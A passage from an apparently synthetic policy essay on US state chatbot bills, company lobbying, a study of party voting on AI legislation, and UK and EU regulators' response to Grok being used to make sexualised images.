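| An exemption for chatbots inside another service | All but Georgia | Could exempt popular chatbots from Meta and Google |
| Limits on legal action by victims | All six, to different degrees | The strictest bills leave enforcement to the attorney general |
| A narrow test of when a user counts as a child | All six, in different words | A company may avoid the rules for children if it only suspects a user's age |

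Suppose a 14-year-old has the same romantic conversation with two chatbots, one in its own app and one built into a social network. Under the exemption, only the company with the separate app would have to follow the rules. Character.AI, the product in the Setzer case, has its own app, so a legislator could respond to that story with a bill that exempted some much larger companies.

The wording on age also varied. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. In Arizona, the extra duties covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so they would not apply to a child who used a chatbot without an account.

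Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, alleged that lobbyists supply whole bills and then use other groups to create an appearance of local support.

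This shows that Google tried to influence the text in at least one state, but not that it wrote any of the six bills. Legislators copy each other without help from companies, as New York's did with California's definitions. The shared exemptions are more suspicious than the shared structure, because the sponsors could not have copied them from Oregon. Dated drafts, or emails between lobbyists and legislative staff, would show who introduced the exemptions.

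Google has also tried to influence which harms get new laws. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that the company's plan would create a new regulator for dangers from the most advanced models and leave more familiar harms mostly under existing law. Sorting harms this way is framing in Entman's sense, by a company rather than a reporter. The article is commentary, and there are reasonable arguments for treating a biological weapon differently from a misleading chatbot. Still, a company would usually prefer a special regulator for rare disasters to new duties on its everyday products.

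The effect of political donations is harder to interpret. Sludge's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026) found that Google gave the Democratic Attorneys General Association, which helps elect Democratic attorneys general, $250,000 in June and $50,000 the previous November. Such donations matter more if a law leaves enforcement to attorneys general. But they don't prove that anyone did Google a favour, and attorneys general from both parties have taken AI companies to court.

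Coverage may therefore have led legislators to consider regulating chatbots, while companies influenced the terms. California's SB 243, which lost its audit requirement and its ban on encouraging use, fits this pattern. SB 53 was also weakened after industry objections, although no comparable victim story preceded it, so companies can change a bill's terms regardless of what prompted the bill.

This influence has limits. By September, Colorado and Georgia had chatbot laws requiring companies to estimate users' ages, although Bagchi had objected that verifying a minor's age invades privacy. New York banned flattery, and Illinois kept its audits despite criticism from TechNet, a trade group. Companies also disagree with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a committee there that matching state laws could "help create a de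 facto national direction of travel". A company that operates in every state may be better off with one moderate rule than with a dozen different ones.

### Party and the economy

A legislator might also vote for an AI bill out of party loyalty or ideology, regardless of the news. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, tested this with more than 1,700 votes in 32 state roll calls from 2019 to 2022. They divided the bills into those that protected consumers, such as by limiting facial recognition, and the rest, which mostly promoted economic development.

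On consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after the researchers accounted for party. On the other bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect.

The 16-point gap is real but would rarely defeat a bill. In a chamber with 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, those rates would produce about 90 votes in favour. Leaders seldom bring a bill to a final vote unless they expect it to pass. Party therefore probably matters more earlier, when a committee chair decides which bills get a hearing, and a study of final votes misses most of that effect.

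Parinandi and colleagues also found that states were less likely to pass AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that legislators feared voters would associate AI with lost jobs. This is plausible, but unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted legislative sessions, so legislatures may have had less time. The inflation result is even weaker because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state, and covered only a few years. Anything else that changed across the country in those years could have produced the same pattern.

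In some of the models, however, individual legislators were more likely to vote yes when the economy was bad. A poor economy might reduce the number of AI laws while making the surviving bills easier to support, but the study does not establish this.

The study's findings describe an earlier period. Legislators enacted only 27 of the 181 AI bills in its data for 2018 to 2022. In 2026, states had enacted about 109 AI laws by July, according to a New York University tally in Sludge. The study also found no sign that states followed their neighbours or politically similar states, but Illinois has since openly built on laws from California and New York.

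Party affiliation also explains little about the best-known recent laws. SB 53 passed an Assembly committee 10–0 in July 2025. The Illinois House approved SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens* reports that Republicans also helped to pass SB 243 through its committees. A bereaved mother often appeared with that bill's sponsor, which may have made it harder to oppose, but SB 315 won support from both parties without such an advocate.

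Parinandi and colleagues did not measure news coverage, so their results cannot show whether party matters more than the press. A better test would be to count stories about AI failures in each state before each vote and compare legislators of the same party who had seen different amounts of coverage.

### Grok and laws already in force

Coverage can also lead officials to enforce an existing law. In January 2026 news outlets reported that people on the social network X were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make women in photographs appear undressed or nearly undressed. Some of the images showed children. Britain and the European Union already had laws that required large platforms to deal with illegal content.

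| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain what it has done to protect users |
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 26 January | The Commission opens formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act |

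Both regulators asked whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal images, as the law already required. They began formal investigations within weeks, whereas California took about a year to get from Megan Garcia's lawsuit to a signed chatbot law. An investigation is only a first step, though, and does not show that X broke the law.

The timing supports the claim that publicity prompted enforcement, and Ofcom referred to reports about Grok when it announced its investigation. But the evidence was on a public network, as it was with Twitter's cropping tool, so victims, politicians and officials could see it without news coverage.

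Existing law let regulators act at once on the images that people shared on X, but other parts of the problem still needed legislation. On 12 January the British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Parliament had already passed the offence in 2025, and publicity seems to have sped up its introduction. The Online Safety Act also did not cover every chatbot that people use outside a social network, and in February the government promised to close that gap.

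### Fake citations and the lack of new statutes

The response to invented court citations suggests that news coverage does not reliably produce legislation. These citations have been in the news since 2023, but the main response has come from judges rather than legislatures. None of the three frontier laws regulates ordinary false statements, and New York's chatbot law has no general rule against them.

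One reason is that courts, like Ofcom, already had rules they could use, so judges could fine lawyers without waiting for a legislature. Another is that a client may lose money or a case because of a false citation, but a legislator would find it harder to campaign on that than on a child's death.

These explanations work less well for false medical advice, which can kill and which no court rule prevents. The difficulty of writing a remedy probably matters more there. Unlike a rule on notices or crisis numbers, a ban on every false answer would be impossible to obey, because no developer can promise that a general chatbot will make no mistakes. The attorneys general came close to this problem when they defined "delusional outputs" broadly enough to include any false statement.

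A more practical law would require companies to publish their models' error rates on a standard test. The state would have to avoid scoring that, according to Kalai and colleagues, encourages models to guess.
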